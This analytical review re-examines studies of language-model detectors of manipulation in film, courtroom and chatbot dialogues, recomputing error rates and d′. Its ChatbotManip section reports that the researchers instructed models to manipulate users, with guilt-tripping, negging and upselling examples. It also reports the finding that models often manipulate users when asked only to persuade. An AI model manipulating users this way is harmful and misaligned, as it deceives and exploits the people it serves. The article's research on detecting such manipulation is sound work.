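| | Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | Llama-3.1-8B, few-shot | Mistral-7B, zero-shot | Mistral-7B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy on the manipulator | 48% | 45% | 34% | 48% |
| Published exact match on tactics | 24% | 13% | 4% | 22% |
| Published Jaccard coefficient | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
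| Manipulative dialogues detected, out of 95 | 57 | 77 | 89 | 71 |
| Detected, with the right manipulator | 37 | 50 | 47 | 42 |
| Detected, with exactly the right tactics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard coefficient on the 95 manipulative dialogues | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Each model got the full set of tactics right in at most one manipulative dialogue. This may be because the published prompt includes an instruction to choose tactics from an "allowed list" but doesn't contain the list. If the models never received the list, they had to guess the annotators' name for each tactic.

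When the models detected manipulation, they correctly named the manipulator in 53% to 65% of cases. Guessing randomly between plaintiff and defendant would be right about half the time at best, since the manipulator is sometimes a lawyer or the judge. Mistral-7B's zero-shot result, 47 out of 89, is hardly better than guessing.

The published scores can also fall when a model improves on the manipulative dialogues. When given examples, Llama-3.1-8B named the right manipulator in 50 of these dialogues, up from 37, but its published accuracy dropped from 48% to 45% because it gave fewer correct "no" answers.

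### A right verdict from a wrong reading

Sheshanarayana and colleagues use the parents' dispute about their daughter's birthday party to illustrate the problem. GPT-4o correctly answered that the dialogue was manipulative. But it named the plaintiff as the manipulator and guilt-tripping as the tactic, and both answers differed from the annotators' choices.

A presence test checks only whether the model recognizes that a dialogue is manipulative. A "yes" can be correct whether the model detected the manipulation the annotators found, misread an innocent remark by the other speaker, or reacted to the general tone of the quarrel. Since well over half the dialogues in LegalCon are manipulative, a model can often be right for a bad reason. Zero-shot Mistral-7B gave 89 correct "yes" answers, but in 42 of them it named the wrong person or failed to name anyone in the form the test required.

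Such mistakes matter more outside a benchmark. Someone who tells a controlling partner "you're hurting me" is complaining about real harm, but GPT-4 Turbo tends to label people as "playing the victim" and could classify the complaint as manipulation. If a tool reported only that the conversation was manipulative, users wouldn't see this error, and each partner could assume the warning was about the other.

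Abdidizaji and colleagues trained their models to point to the manipulative lines, which at least makes the models' judgments easier to check. In one of their demonstrations, Person1 feels obliged to go somewhere because of a man's position. Person2 asks them not to go, says the man can't be trusted and suggests filing a report, but Person1 insists that it's nothing. The model marked both of Person2's lines as manipulative and described them as attempts to control Person1 and undermine their autonomy, but they could just as well be a friend's attempt to protect Person1 from the man.

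## Do better prompts or extra training fix the errors?

Abdidizaji and colleagues tried one of the simplest remedies, adding solved examples to the prompt, on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta. Without examples, the model answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 33% of the test dialogues from MentalManip's consensus subset. With four examples, two manipulative and two not, it was right for 68%. The researchers concluded that the examples had helped it detect manipulation.

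The precision and recall, however, indicate that the examples moved the model from answering "no" almost every time to answering "yes" almost every time. Without examples, it flagged 4% of the manipulative dialogues and about 3% of the harmless ones. With examples, it flagged 91% and about 84%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 69%.

Higher accuracy can mean that a model has become better at telling manipulative dialogues from harmless ones, or just that it answers "yes" more readily. Researchers who study perception separate these effects with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

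d′ = z(share of manipulative dialogues flagged) − z(share of harmless dialogues flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that flags both kinds of dialogue equally often has a d′ of 0. One that flags 90% of the manipulative dialogues and 10% of the harmless ones has a d′ of 2.6.

The examples raised Llama-3.2-1B's d′ only from 0.2 to 0.3. With plain prompts, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 Chat reach about 0.7 and 0.9 on MentalManip.

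Changing the threshold for "yes" should leave d′ unchanged if the model in effect scores each dialogue and the scores for the two classes form bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. d′ is also unstable when a model flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. With test sets of several hundred dialogues, a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 in d′ can easily be due to chance.

### Worked examples

Wang and colleagues had more success using examples with GPT-4 Turbo. The number of manipulative dialogues it missed fell from 127 to 83 of 399, while its false positives rose only slightly, from 73 to 78 of 184 harmless dialogues. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.4%, and d′ rose from 0.7 to 1.0.

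When Ma and colleagues gave the same model three examples, misses fell only from 187 to 180 and false positives from 96 to 94, on a test set 50% larger than Wang and colleagues'. Ma's prompt contained one manipulative dialogue and two harmless ones, while Wang's contained two manipulative and one harmless. The mix may have affected how readily the model answered "yes". But both groups chose their examples at random, so the particular dialogues could matter just as much.

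### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o detect manipulation better when asked to reason step by step before answering. When the prompts included no worked examples, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.9% to 72.4%. The published scores imply about eight more false positives and one more missed case of manipulation on the usual test set of 583 dialogues.

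GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.1%, but mostly because it answered "yes" more often. The number of manipulative dialogues it missed fell from about 69 to 20, while the number it wrongly flagged as manipulative rose from about 110 to 144.

The researchers then read some of GPT-4o's explanations and found that the model put too much weight on how people spoke, treated vague or neutral replies as signs of manipulation, and misread fragmented or informal speech. It also seemed biased towards conflict and reported manipulation in harmless situations. This was a pilot check without counts, but the findings fit the scores, because a model prompted to reason about a quarrel can nearly always find something suspicious in it.

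Two students wrote out step-by-step reasoning for 42 dialogues as examples for another version of the prompt. With this few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o reached 77.8% accuracy, the highest in the experiment, and the researchers called the method exceptional.

That result probably rests on very few dialogues. All the published scores in this setting, for both models, exactly fit a test set of 18 dialogues, 11 manipulative and 7 harmless, but not the mix of dialogues behind the other results. On a set that size, GPT-4o's 77.8% would be 14 correct answers. One fewer would have lowered its score to 72.2%, below its result with a plain prompt. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that worked reasoning helps.

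Newer reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning without being asked. DeepSeek-R1 still flagged about 82% of the harmless dialogues in MentalManip as manipulative.

### Asking about each speaker's intent

Ma and colleagues developed intent-aware prompting, which takes three steps:

1. The model reads the whole dialogue and summarises the first speaker's intent.
2. It does the same for the second speaker.
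3. It receives the dialogue again with both summaries and decides whether there is manipulation.

They designed this method to reduce misses, although GPT-4 Turbo's miss rate with a plain prompt was no higher than its false positive rate.

The table compares their results for GPT-4 Turbo, tested on about 605 manipulative and 270 harmless dialogues, with the chain-of-thought study's results for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o counts are estimates for a test set of 399 manipulative and 184 harmless dialogues.

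| Model and prompt | Misses | False positives | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain | 187 (31%) | 96 (36%) | 67.7% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 180 (30%) | 94 (35%) | 68.7% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 159 (26%) | 101 (37%) | 70.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intent-aware | 130 (21%) | 110 (41%) | 72.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 19 (5%) | 133 (72%) | 73.9% | 1.1 |
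| GPT-4o, three examples | 8 (2%) | 131 (71%) | 76.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 20 (5%) | 141 (77%) | 72.4% | 0.9 |

Intent-aware prompting raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by almost five percentage points. It prevented 57 misses and added 14 false positives, but those counts differ so much partly because the test set contained more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as harmless ones. The miss rate fell by nine percentage points, while the false positive rate rose by five. Most of this change could have come from the model answering "yes" more readily, with perhaps a small improvement in telling the two kinds of dialogue apart.

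Ma and colleagues also checked the intent summaries for 50 manipulative dialogues. Two people decided who the manipulator was in each dialogue, agreeing in 74% of cases and settling the rest by discussion. The summaries identified the right person or people 82% of the time. This is encouraging for identifying manipulators, but the check included no harmless dialogues, so it didn't test whether the summaries attribute sinister motives to innocent speakers, which would produce false positives.

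When Gao and colleagues tried the same method on small models, it sometimes had the opposite effect. On MentalManip, Phi-3.5-mini's misses rose from about 25 to 110 of the 403 manipulative dialogues, while its false positives fell from about 150 to 86 of the 180 non-manipulative ones. Qwen2.5-3B also answered "yes" less often, and its accuracy dropped from 62.4% to 46.1%. A developer who adopted the prompt to catch more manipulation could catch much less with a different model.

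Chain-of-thought prompting hurt the performance of Qwen2.5-3B even more, which then missed 85% of the manipulative dialogues. The test may have been unfair, because Gao and colleagues limited the small models' output to a single token, roughly one word, which would leave no room for reasoning. But they also state that the competing methods kept their original settings, so it is unclear whether the limit applied in this test.

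### Listing behaviour before judging it

SELF-PERCEPT, a prompting method from Khanna and colleagues, draws on self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do. The model first lists what each participant says and does, including non-verbal cues, and notes where words and actions conflict. It then uses the list to infer the participants' attitudes, decide whether there is manipulation and name the tactic. Khanna and colleagues give a sigh that accompanies agreement as one example of a useful cue, although many transcripts would leave it out.

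Khanna and colleagues tested the method on naming tactics. These are the accuracies they report for MultiManip:

| Model | Plain prompt | Two examples | Chain-of-thought | SELF-PERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 39% | 34% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 22% | 28% | 30% |

The gain is large over a plain prompt but only two or three points over the best ordinary alternative, or about four to seven dialogues out of 220. The scores are also unreliable. GPT-4o's F1 with SELF-PERCEPT (0.37) is higher than its precision (0.31) and recall (0.20) allow, and most of the paper's results for MultiManip have the same problem.

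The SELF-PERCEPT paper reports that its prompting method raised GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying manipulation tactics in MentalManip from 11% to 45%. But the 11% appears to be GPT-4 Turbo's score, so some of the improvement may come from the change of model.

The tests by Gao and colleagues give better evidence for SELF-PERCEPT, at least on courtroom dialogue. On LegalCon, MiniCPM3-4B flagged all 81 harmless test dialogues with a plain prompt but only 50 with SELF-PERCEPT, while its misses rose only from 3 to 5 of the 127 manipulative dialogues. Phi-3.5-mini's false positives fell from 54 to 2, though its misses rose from 38 to 78. Both models became noticeably better at telling manipulative dialogues from harmless ones. Listing the speakers' behaviour may help more in LegalCon's long exchanges than in a few lines of film dialogue. On the film dialogue, SELF-PERCEPT gave Phi-3.5-mini 37 more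 misses and only 17 fewer false positives.

### Four agents in a courtroom

CLAIM, from Sheshanarayana and colleagues, also begins with the speakers' intentions. A model works through the dialogue and infers what each speaker wants. The dialogue and these inferences then go to four "agents", each a language model with its own job:

- The detector decides whether there is manipulation.
- The analyser identifies the main manipulator and the tactics.
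- The evidence agent extracts passages that support those answers.
- The meta agent combines the results into the final labels.

All four models are versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on LegalCon, so CLAIM is a training method as well as a prompting method. The counts in the table are calculated from the published scores for 95 manipulative and 61 harmless dialogues. The fourth column is based on the assumption that a correct "no" was also scored as a correct answer about the manipulator.

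| Mistral-7B with | Misses | False positives | Manipulative dialogues with the right manipulator | Accuracy on presence | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6 | 55 | 47 | 60.9% | 0.2 |
| Five examples | 24 | 28 | 42 | 66.7% | 0.8 |
| Inferred intents only | 31 | 21 | 42 | 66.7% | 0.9 |
| Full CLAIM | 17 | 25 | 59 | 73.1% | 1.1 |

With a plain prompt, Mistral-7B flagged nearly every dialogue as manipulative, so almost any change would have improved it. Giving it five examples improved its accuracy as much as giving it the inferred intents. The full system got ten more dialogues right than either and was also better at identifying the manipulator, which it did correctly in 59 of the 78 manipulative dialogues it detected. It still named the exact set of tactics in only about four of the 95 dialogues.

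Sheshanarayana and colleagues don't report a comparison with a single Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the same dialogues, so the experiment doesn't show that four agents are better than one. Gao and colleagues later tested the smaller MiniCPM3-4B on LegalCon, and it scored 73.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, without agents or inferred intents. The two studies split LegalCon differently, but fine-tuning could account for much of CLAIM's gain.

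### Training on other kinds of harmful text

Many datasets on abuse and mental health predate MentalManip. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on seven of them, one at a time, to see whether the training would help it detect manipulation. The datasets covered stress, depression and suicide, delicate topics, hate speech (two datasets), offensive replies, and malevolence in dialogue.

Training on other datasets mostly did not help the model detect manipulation. Without fine-tuning, its accuracy on the consensus subset was 69.6%. Training on six of the datasets left accuracy between 69.1% and 70.2%. Training on Dreaddit, a stress dataset, raised it to 72.7%, but the model still flagged about 152 of the 184 harmless dialogues as manipulative.

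The much smaller RoBERTa had more varied results, most of them worse. After training on hateful comments about Fox News articles, it detected none of the manipulative dialogues and scored 31.2%. After training on offensive Reddit replies, it detected only a third of them. These poor results are not surprising, because much manipulation is polite and much abuse is not manipulative.

### Training on MentalManip itself

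Fine-tuning on about 1,750 dialogues from MentalManip worked much better. It raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy to 76.8%, with 66 misses and 69 false positives. GPT-4 Turbo with a plain prompt had about twice as many misses and slightly more false positives, so the improvement did not come from answering "yes" more readily.

RoBERTa reached 76.6%, only one correct answer fewer than the other trained model, although it has about a hundredth as many parameters. On this task, a model with a little over a hundred million parameters, trained on the right examples, outperformed a large general model. On the majority version of the dataset, which includes the disputed dialogues, the two trained models scored 74.8% and 74.3%, not far above the 72% that always answering "manipulative" would score.

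Abdidizaji and colleagues added a step that trains the model to locate the manipulation. To create the training data, they asked a reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, ten times which lines of each conversation were manipulative. Another Llama model combined the ten answers into one. They fine-tuned small Llama 3 models to output the numbers of the manipulative lines, froze the fine-tuned models, and then trained additional parameters to give the yes-or-no answer.

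The reasoning model was not very consistent. For the six-line dialogue in which one speaker assures another that they would be happy together, it gave five different answers in ten runs. The most common answer, given four times, was that all three of the first speaker's lines were manipulative, and this became the training label. The prompt also stated as fact that some lines were manipulative, which would encourage the model to label lines as manipulative even in a harmless dialogue. Abdidizaji and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this.

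Even so, the trained Llama-3.2-3B scored 82.6% on the consensus subset, the best result here. It missed 11% of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. The second figure is approximate because the published accuracy does not quite match the precision and recall. The one-billion-parameter version scored 81.9%, so size again made little difference.

It is hard to say how much the line-finding step contributed, because Abdidizaji and colleagues compare their models with Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, but not with the same Llama 3 models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Some of the six-point gain could come from the newer models or from a different data split.

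### How MentalMAD works

Gao and colleagues' method, MentalMAD, combines generated dialogues with a more elaborate training schedule. A large "teacher" model, Llama-3-70B, produces material for training a much smaller "student" model.

The teacher first writes new dialogues, each based on two existing dialogues with the same label. It picks out lines that do different things in conversation, such as requesting or accusing, then recombines and changes them. Next, it analyzes why the two originals have their label and revises the new dialogue to fit. The new dialogue inherits the label, so nobody has to annotate it.

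Three people reviewed 200 of these dialogues and rated their quality 4.0 out of 5 on average. At least two of the three agreed with the inherited label in 186 cases. Of the other 14 dialogues, 11 were labeled harmless, which is about 11% of the reviewed dialogues with that label, compared with 3% of those labeled manipulative. Some of the new training data may have taught student models to accept manipulation as harmless, or the reviewers may have been stricter than the original annotators.

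The teacher model also explains the labels. This is easy for a manipulative dialogue, where it can cite a backhanded compliment or a veiled threat. For a harmless dialogue, it tends to list what is missing, such as threats, gaslighting or emotional appeals. Such a list could fit almost any harmless conversation, so the student model learns little from it.

To get around this, Gao and colleagues have the teacher write a deliberately wrong explanation and then criticise it. For a harmless dialogue, the teacher has to argue that an innocent remark is manipulative, then explain why it is not. This gives the student something specific to learn from.

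The student has three tasks: to criticise wrong explanations, to give a verdict with an explanation, and to answer yes or no. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are its errors on those tasks, training minimises a different sum in each phase:

- Phase 1: L₁ + L₂ + L₃
- Phase 2: L₂ + L₃
- Phase 3: L₃

The student goes through the data once in each phase. The aim is for it to learn from the explanations first without letting them interfere with the final yes-or-no task.

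### What MentalMAD achieved

Gao and colleagues trained three students with three to four billion parameters each. These are the best results for each collection:

| Collection | Student | Misses | False positives | Accuracy | Always "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip, consensus subset | MiniCPM3-4B | 41 of 403 | 84 of 180 | 78.6% | 69.1% |
| ReaMent, consensus subset | Phi-3.5-mini | 80 of 472 | 46 of 199 | 81.2% | 70.3% |
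| LegalCon | MiniCPM3-4B | 1 of 127 | 17 of 81 | 91.3% | 61.1% |

All three results are far better than the 72.6%, 70.9% and 64.9% that GPT-5 Chat scored with a plain prompt. The students also outperformed their teacher, which was given the correct label when it wrote its explanations but not when Gao and colleagues tested it.

The paper's abstract reports a 14.0% improvement in accuracy over the strongest baseline. This relative gain is the largest of nine comparisons and comes from Phi-3.5-mini, whose accuracy on LegalCon rose 10.6 points, from 75.5% to 86.1%. The best student models beat the same models trained with the strongest rival method by only 1.4 to 2.1 points. That method, "distilling step-by-step", trains a student on the teacher's verdicts and explanations without the generated dialogues or the wrong explanations.

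For film dialogue, it is doubtful that MentalMAD improved on simpler training at all, other than by changing the balance of errors:

| Training on MentalManip | Miss rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning (2024) | 10% | 53% | 76.6% | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, ordinary fine-tuning (2024) | 17% | 38% | 76.8% | 1.3 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 4% | 67% | 76.5% | 1.3 |
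| MiniCPM3-4B, distilling step-by-step | 1% | 71% | 77.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, MentalMAD | 10% | 47% | 78.6% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained first to find the lines | 11% | About 30% | 82.6% | About 1.7 |

(Gao and colleagues print 75.6% for MiniCPM3-4B with ordinary fine-tuning, but the other scores imply 76.5%, so two digits have probably changed places.)

MentalMAD produced 43 fewer false positives and 35 more misses than distilling step-by-step. Many users would welcome that trade-off, since a false positive rate of 71% makes a detector almost useless. But a higher threshold for "yes" might have achieved much the same without the generated dialogues and extra training tasks, since the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

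MentalMAD helped more on the web-video dialogues in ReaMent. Compared with distilling step-by-step, it cut Phi-3.5-mini's false positives from 93 to 46 but raised its misses from 47 to 80, and d′ rose from 1.4 to 1.7. For the other two student models, d′ rose by at least as much. This is better evidence that the method teaches a model to tell manipulative from harmless dialogue, and not just to answer "yes" less often.

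The high score on LegalCon warrants more caution. If most of the manipulative dialogues in the collection came from television, a trained model could score well just by distinguishing televised disputes from Supreme Court arguments.

Even these detectors would give mostly false warnings where manipulation is rare. If one conversation in twenty were manipulative and the best ReaMent student's error rates stayed the same, only about one in six of the conversations it flagged would be manipulative.

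### Which parts of MentalMAD matter?

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and retrained MiniCPM3-4B on ReaMent. The counts come from the published precision and recall:

| Version | Misses (of 472) | False positives (of 199) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45 | 91 | 79.7% | 1.4 |
| No generated dialogues | 14 | 147 | 76.0% | 1.2 |
| No criticism of wrong explanations | 32 | 123 | 76.9% | 1.2 |
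| No verdicts with explanations | 53 | 96 | 77.8% | 1.3 |
| All tasks together throughout | 30 | 129 | 76.3% | 1.1 |
| Phases in reverse order | 17 | 150 | 75.1% | 1.1 |

Every change lowered accuracy, by two to five points. Removing the criticism of wrong explanations added 32 false positives, which supports the idea that this criticism helps the student classify harmless dialogues correctly. Reversing the training phases produced the most false positives, perhaps because the last phase then trained the student on all three tasks together instead of on yes-or-no answers alone. Each difference in d′ is small enough to be due to chance, but all five are in the same direction.

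In a separate test, repeating existing dialogues produced more than half of the gain that came from adding generated ones. The test's starting scores match those of Phi-3.5-mini on LegalCon, where ordinary fine-tuning gave 59.1%, slightly less than always answering "manipulative". Adding the generated dialogues raised this to 66.8%, while repeating existing dialogues to reach the same amount of data raised it to 63.5%.

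The explanations can also be weak. In one MentalManip dialogue, a character tells another, Logan, that survival demands sacrifice and that their kind must protect itself. A student model trained with MentalMAD correctly classified this as manipulative and cited the appeal to a noble cause. But it also cited the use of the names "Logan" and "Wolverine" as a manipulative attempt to create familiarity, which could lead a user to mistake ordinary use of a name for manipulation.

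### Does the training carry over?

All of these fine-tuned models were trained on one dataset and tested on other dialogues from the same dataset. They could therefore have learned its peculiarities, including how its annotators decided what counted as manipulation and how its creators selected the harmless dialogues. A better test is to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another.

*ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6,171 synthetic chat dialogues about violence against women and girls. It used GPT-5.2 to write the dialogues and based the stories on official crime definitions and British reviews of domestic homicides. Each dialogue belongs to one of 200 longer stories and has an escalation level from 0 (normal interaction) to 4 (severe threats or violence).

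A detector trained only on MentalManip had a macro F1 of 0.755 on these dialogues, slightly higher than the 0.731 that fine-tuned Llama-2-13B reached on MentalManip itself. The share of dialogues it flagged rose with each escalation level. Some of what it learned from film scripts clearly carried over, although threats and open intimidation are probably easier to detect than the subtler tactics in MentalManip.

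The false alarms seem to have carried over too. The detector flagged 37% of the dialogues at the lowest level, about the same as Llama-2-13B's false positive rate on harmless film dialogue. Some of those flags may be reasonable, since even a friendly chat in one of these stories can contain early signs of control.

Lyu and colleagues also tried the reverse, training a detector on the synthetic dialogues before fine-tuning it on 500 examples from MentalManip. It did much better on the synthetic dialogues than a detector trained on MentalManip alone, but no better on MentalManip. They measured this with AUC, which does not depend on a threshold and is the probability that a detector scores a random manipulative dialogue higher than a random harmless one. On MentalManip, the AUC was about 0.81 with or without the synthetic data. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to a d′ of about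 1.2, the same as RoBERTa's in 2024.

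## Do the findings hold for chatbot conversations and for speech?

Contro and colleagues used language models to write the conversations in ChatbotManip, each between a chatbot and a user. They instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user, to persuade them, or simply to help. The researchers therefore at least know what the chatbot was told to do, whereas annotators of film scripts and court transcripts have to guess what a speaker intended.

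### Conversations written to order

GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B generated the conversations. The settings were consumer advice, personal advice, advice to citizens and arguments about controversial propositions.

One prompt describes "FamilyPass", an assistant that helps families with young children through airport security. It lists four things the assistant could sell, names a paid fast pass as the one to push, and defines guilt-tripping, the method to use. The model had to write a realistic conversation of at least ten turns, report what the user finally chose, and rate from 1 to 10 how well the conversation represented guilt-tripping.

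Because one model wrote both sides, the invented user may start to doubt themselves whenever the chatbot applies pressure. That could help a detector, since self-doubt is a sign of pressure, but a real customer might close the window without expressing any doubt.

The seven tactics come from Robert Noggle, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. They are gaslighting, guilt-tripping, peer pressure, negging, reciprocity pressure, emotional blackmail and fear enhancement, which means playing up something the user fears will happen if they don't comply. The broad definition of gaslighting covers making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice, and it doesn't require a false claim about what happened. Read literally, it could include an honest adviser talking a client out of a bad investment.

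In one conversation written to show negging, a user struggles to keep meetings on the agenda, and the chatbot recommends a premium version of its software. The user replies that they usually manage okay. The chatbot answers that without the upgrade, meetings can feel "almost like you're not quite hitting your stride as a leader", and the user admits to wanting to be seen as an effective one. A fairly ordinary salesperson might say the same thing as the chatbot. The chatbot's reply is negging, but it also fits the definition of gaslighting, because it undermined the user's initial trust in their own judgment.

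Seven annotators rated the conversations on a seven-point scale for manipulation in general and for each tactic. For the detection tests, Contro and colleagues counted an average rating of 4 or more as a "yes". They describe this as agreement or strong agreement, which would be correct on a five-point scale. But if the seven points were numbered from 1 to 7, 4 is neutral, and a conversation with a neutral average rating would count as manipulative.

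### Persuasive or manipulative?

The annotators saw manipulation in about 84% of the conversations in which the chatbot was told to manipulate and in 10% of those in which it was told to help, so they didn't simply regard all chatbots as manipulative.

When the instructions asked only for persuasion, the annotators still saw manipulation in 75% of the conversations. They saw gaslighting in 56% and guilt-tripping in 26%. Contro and colleagues conclude that models often manipulate when asked to be persuasive, and they found this with all three models.

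This conclusion is reasonable for manipulation in general, but the gaslighting figure is weaker evidence. Under such a broad definition, many attempts to change someone's mind could count as gaslighting, and the annotators often disagreed about it. The persuasive chatbots were also trying to steer the user towards a goal of their own. An annotator who thinks an assistant shouldn't secretly push an outcome might call the conversation manipulative however good the arguments are, so the 75% may partly reflect what the annotators thought a chatbot was entitled to do.

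### Detecting a manipulative chatbot

Contro and colleagues wanted to know whether a program on the user's own device could watch for manipulation, since sending private conversations to a large remote model is itself a risk to privacy. They trained three small models:

- Longformer and DeBERTa are language models that can read long texts. The conversations average more than 700 tokens, too many for an ordinary BERT model to read at once.
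- The third system uses BERT to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. A BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence in both directions, then goes through these lists and gives a verdict on the whole conversation.

The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the conversations and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every conversation was used for testing once. They also tested larger models without extra training, giving them the conversations and the definitions of the tactics. Every system answered eight yes-or-no questions, one about manipulation in general and one about each tactic.

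The paper gives detailed scores on the general question for two systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in 2025, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.96 when given no worked examples. BERT with BiLSTM had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.83.

Calculating false positive rates also requires the share of conversations labelled manipulative. Contro and colleagues describe a mix of 80% manipulative, 10% persuasive and 10% helpful instructions. If annotators labelled conversations in each group as manipulative at the reported rates, about 76% of all conversations would have that label. Their table of counts doesn't match the stated mix, so the next table is approximate.

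| Per 100 conversations | Manipulative, found (of 76) | Non-manipulative, flagged (of 24) | Correct | F1, manipulative class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 11 | 86 | 0.91 |
| BERT with BiLSTM | 63 | 17 | 70 | 0.81 |
| Always "manipulative" | 76 | 24 | 76 | 0.86 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better here than any model with a plain prompt on film dialogue. Its d′ was about 1.9, with a range from 1.6 if 80% of the conversations are truly manipulative to 2.2 if 70% are. GPT-5 Chat's d′ on MentalManip was about 0.9.

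BERT with BiLSTM had an F1 of 0.81, lower than a program that always answers "manipulative" would get. The share of manipulative conversations is an estimate, but even if it were only 70%, that program's F1 would be 0.82.

Several things could explain Gemini's success. The conversations are far longer than MentalManip's and so contain more evidence. The models that wrote them worked from definitions of the tactics, and Gemini also received definitions, so it was looking for clear examples of tactics that had been defined for it. The helpful conversations may also be easy to recognise. In one, the user asks about a referendum on nuclear power, and the chatbot discusses safety, jobs and energy security without recommending how to vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also be better at detecting manipulation than the models that other researchers tested on written film dialogue, which did not include it.

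Gemini's false positives are also harder to interpret than those on film dialogue. Going by the stated mix, about 13 of the 24 non-manipulative conversations came from models instructed to manipulate. The annotators either didn't notice the attempt or didn't think it was strong enough to count as manipulation. If Gemini flagged such a conversation, it may have correctly recognised the attempt.

### Naming the chatbot's tactics

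The scores for all the systems are averages over the eight questions. Accuracy is the share of all the yes-or-no answers that were correct.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
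| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| BERT with BiLSTM, trained | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Longformer, trained | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DeBERTa, trained | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Most of the larger models leaned towards answering "no". Llama-3.3-70B was right 72% of the time when it answered "yes", but it found fewer than half of the cases. The three systems with the highest accuracy also had the three lowest F1 scores. When a tactic is uncommon, a system can be right most of the time by answering "no".

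Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not change any model's F1 by more than 0.01. Perplexity R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.58 with examples, the same as GPT-4o without examples. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B had generated some of the conversations, but this gave them no visible advantage.

Of the small trained models, only BERT with BiLSTM had a higher F1 than the prompted models, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was marginally ahead of it. Longformer and DeBERTa had the lowest F1 scores in the experiment. These results contradict Contro and colleagues' statement that the small trained models had a higher F1 than the prompted ones.

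Here are the two best systems' results for each tactic:

| Tactic | Gemini 2.5 Pro: precision | Recall | F1 | BERT with BiLSTM: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaslighting | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Peer pressure | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
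| Negging | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Both systems average an F1 of 0.57 on the seven tactics alone, so Gemini's small lead in the previous table comes entirely from the general question.

Gemini reported fear enhancement almost twice as often as the annotators, much as GPT-4 Turbo over-reported several tactics in film dialogue. But Gemini missed 43% of the gaslighting cases. It may have applied the usual sense of the term, in which someone denies the facts, while the annotators used the broader definition. The trained model had the advantage of learning from the annotators' labels.

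The trained model's 0.75 for gaslighting is less impressive than it looks, because a program that reported gaslighting every time would score 0.72 if gaslighting were as common in the whole collection as in the persuasive conversations (56%). Contro and colleagues also noticed that BERT with BiLSTM tended to report either no tactics or all seven. It seems to have learned a rough distinction between good and bad conversations rather than how to tell the tactics apart. Gemini's pattern of answers was closer to the annotators'.

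### Is any of this ready for use?

Contro and colleagues expect false alarms to far outnumber real cases when a model screens a large volume of conversations. If one chatbot conversation in twenty were manipulative and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the error rates estimated above, only about one in ten flagged conversations would be manipulative. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because most ordinary conversations probably resemble the helpful ones, and the paper doesn't report how often Gemini flagged those.

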